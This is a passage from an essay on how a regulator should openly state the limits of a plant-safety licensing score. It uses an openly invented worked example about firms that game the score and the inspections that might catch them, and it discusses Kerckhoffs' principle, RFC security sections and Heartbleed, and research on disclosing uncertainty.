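It is hard to imagine what evidence would prove this wrong. A better version is below. All the numbers and trials in it are invented.

> The agency assumes an adversary that owns forty plants, employs former inspectors, does not mind risk, and will spend up to $500,000 per plant to pass without improving safety. The scheme defends against forged records, rewritten manuals and temporary clean-ups. It does not defend against moving dangerous work to contractors, because the agency will have no accident records for contractors until 2029, or against bribery of agency staff, which the public prosecutor handles. In a trial, consultants raised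 the scores of six unsafe plants from 60 to 70 without making them safer, at an average cost of $300,000 each, which the adversary can afford. Every licensed plant gets one unannounced inspection. When consultants disguised faults at 60 plants, inspectors found 12, so the agency estimates a 20 per cent chance of detection (margin of error 12 to 32 per cent). A determined firm may hide faults better than the consultants did. Outside experts expect about 20 of the 200 licensed plants to have passed by gaming (estimates range from 8 to 45). Inspections should expose about 4 of the 20, leaving 16 undetected. Workers and neighbours bear the risk of injury, and a public fund pays up to $5 million in compensation per accident. The agency will review the score if more than 15 per cent of applicants in any year score between 70 and 72 (8 per cent did before licensing began), or if inspectors expose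 more than 9 gamed scores. Within 30 days it will stop granting licences on the score alone and will inspect 40 plants chosen at random. An outside panel will decide within six months whether to keep the score.

This version states that the scheme doesn't deter its assumed adversary. With a licence worth $3 million and a fine of $9 million, gaming still earns the company an average of $300,000 per plant after the cost of gaming. Knowing this, the legislature could raise the fine to $10.5 million, which would remove the gain, but if the true chance of detection is only 12 per cent, the fine would have to be $19.5 million. A second, independent inspection with the same chance of detecting gaming would raise detection to 36 per cent and make gaming unprofitable at the existing fine. The legislature could also decide that 16 plants is an acceptable number, but it would have to defend that choice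 to the people who live near them.

A firm that reads the first trigger will aim for a score of 75 instead of 71. The second trigger would miss firms that got better at hiding faults. The agency should therefore repeat the trial with disguised faults every few years.

### Arguments against publishing the limits

A published list of gaps may help firms exploit them. The usual answer comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By analogy, a regulator should publish its rules and keep secret only what it can easily change, such as which plants it will inspect next. Rescorla and Korver reproduce a similar debate about whether mail servers should announce which software they run, in which supporters of openness argue that securing a server is far better than hiding its known weaknesses.

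The analogy is imperfect because a new key makes a cipher safe again, while the contractor loophole will stay open until 2029 whatever the agency publishes. Still, a company with forty plants and former inspectors on its staff probably knows about the loophole already, so secrecy would mostly keep it from voters and smaller firms. Publication does have a drawback, since smaller firms might use the loophole too. A reasonable compromise is to publish the type of attack and the expected harm, but withhold inspection dates and step-by-step methods. If the agency discovers a new loophole that it can close within months, it can tell its overseers immediately and the public after closing it.

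Admitting a limit can also become an excuse for doing nothing about it. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guesses were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive, and the people they advised made larger errors. The experiment concerned conflicts of interest, not security limits, but it is a reason to attach consequences to an admission. The agency in the example has to act within 30 days, and an outside panel decides whether to keep the score.

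Authors may also copy the same empty sentences into every document. One contributor to *Writing Security Considerations*, a discussion on an internet standards mailing list, gives the example of RFC 6520, whose security section said that it raised no new security considerations. The feature it defined later led to Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from the memory of many web servers. The main cause was a programming error, and the RFC had described how to avoid it, so a longer security section might have made no difference. The contributor still thought that the RFC's authors and reviewers should have warned of the danger of getting that step wrong. Reviewers can make boilerplate harder to write by insisting on a fixed list of attacks and on measured figures. It isn't clear how well the RFC rules have worked. McFadden proposed studying more than fifteen years of published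 security sections before anyone revised the rules.

The hardest objection to answer is that estimates of undetected gaming are weak. The tax figures show that this can be true even when an authority has thousands of audits. Trials with disguised faults give more reliable numbers, but only for the tricks that the testers think of. Even if inspectors found all 30 disguised faults in a trial, they could still be missing as many as about 10 per cent of such faults. But leaving out the estimate doesn't remove the uncertainty. A legislature can plan for the experts' range of 8 to 45 gamed licences, wide as it is, whereas the word "robust" suggests that the number is close to zero.

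It is less clear whether such statements change anyone's decisions. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, American policymakers use tax-gap estimates to find sources of unpaid tax and to guide policy. In Britain, the government has funded 5,500 more compliance staff for HMRC. Neither fact shows that the published uncertainty affected a decision, or that officials would have acted differently without the estimates. Stating uncertainty seems to reduce trust only slightly. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found this when they added numerical ranges to figures in experiments published in 2020, one of them on the BBC News website, but the participants were members of the public with nothing to decide. An agency could test the effect on decisions more directly by giving some officials the two-sentence description of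 the safety score and others the longer one, then asking each group how many inspections to fund.
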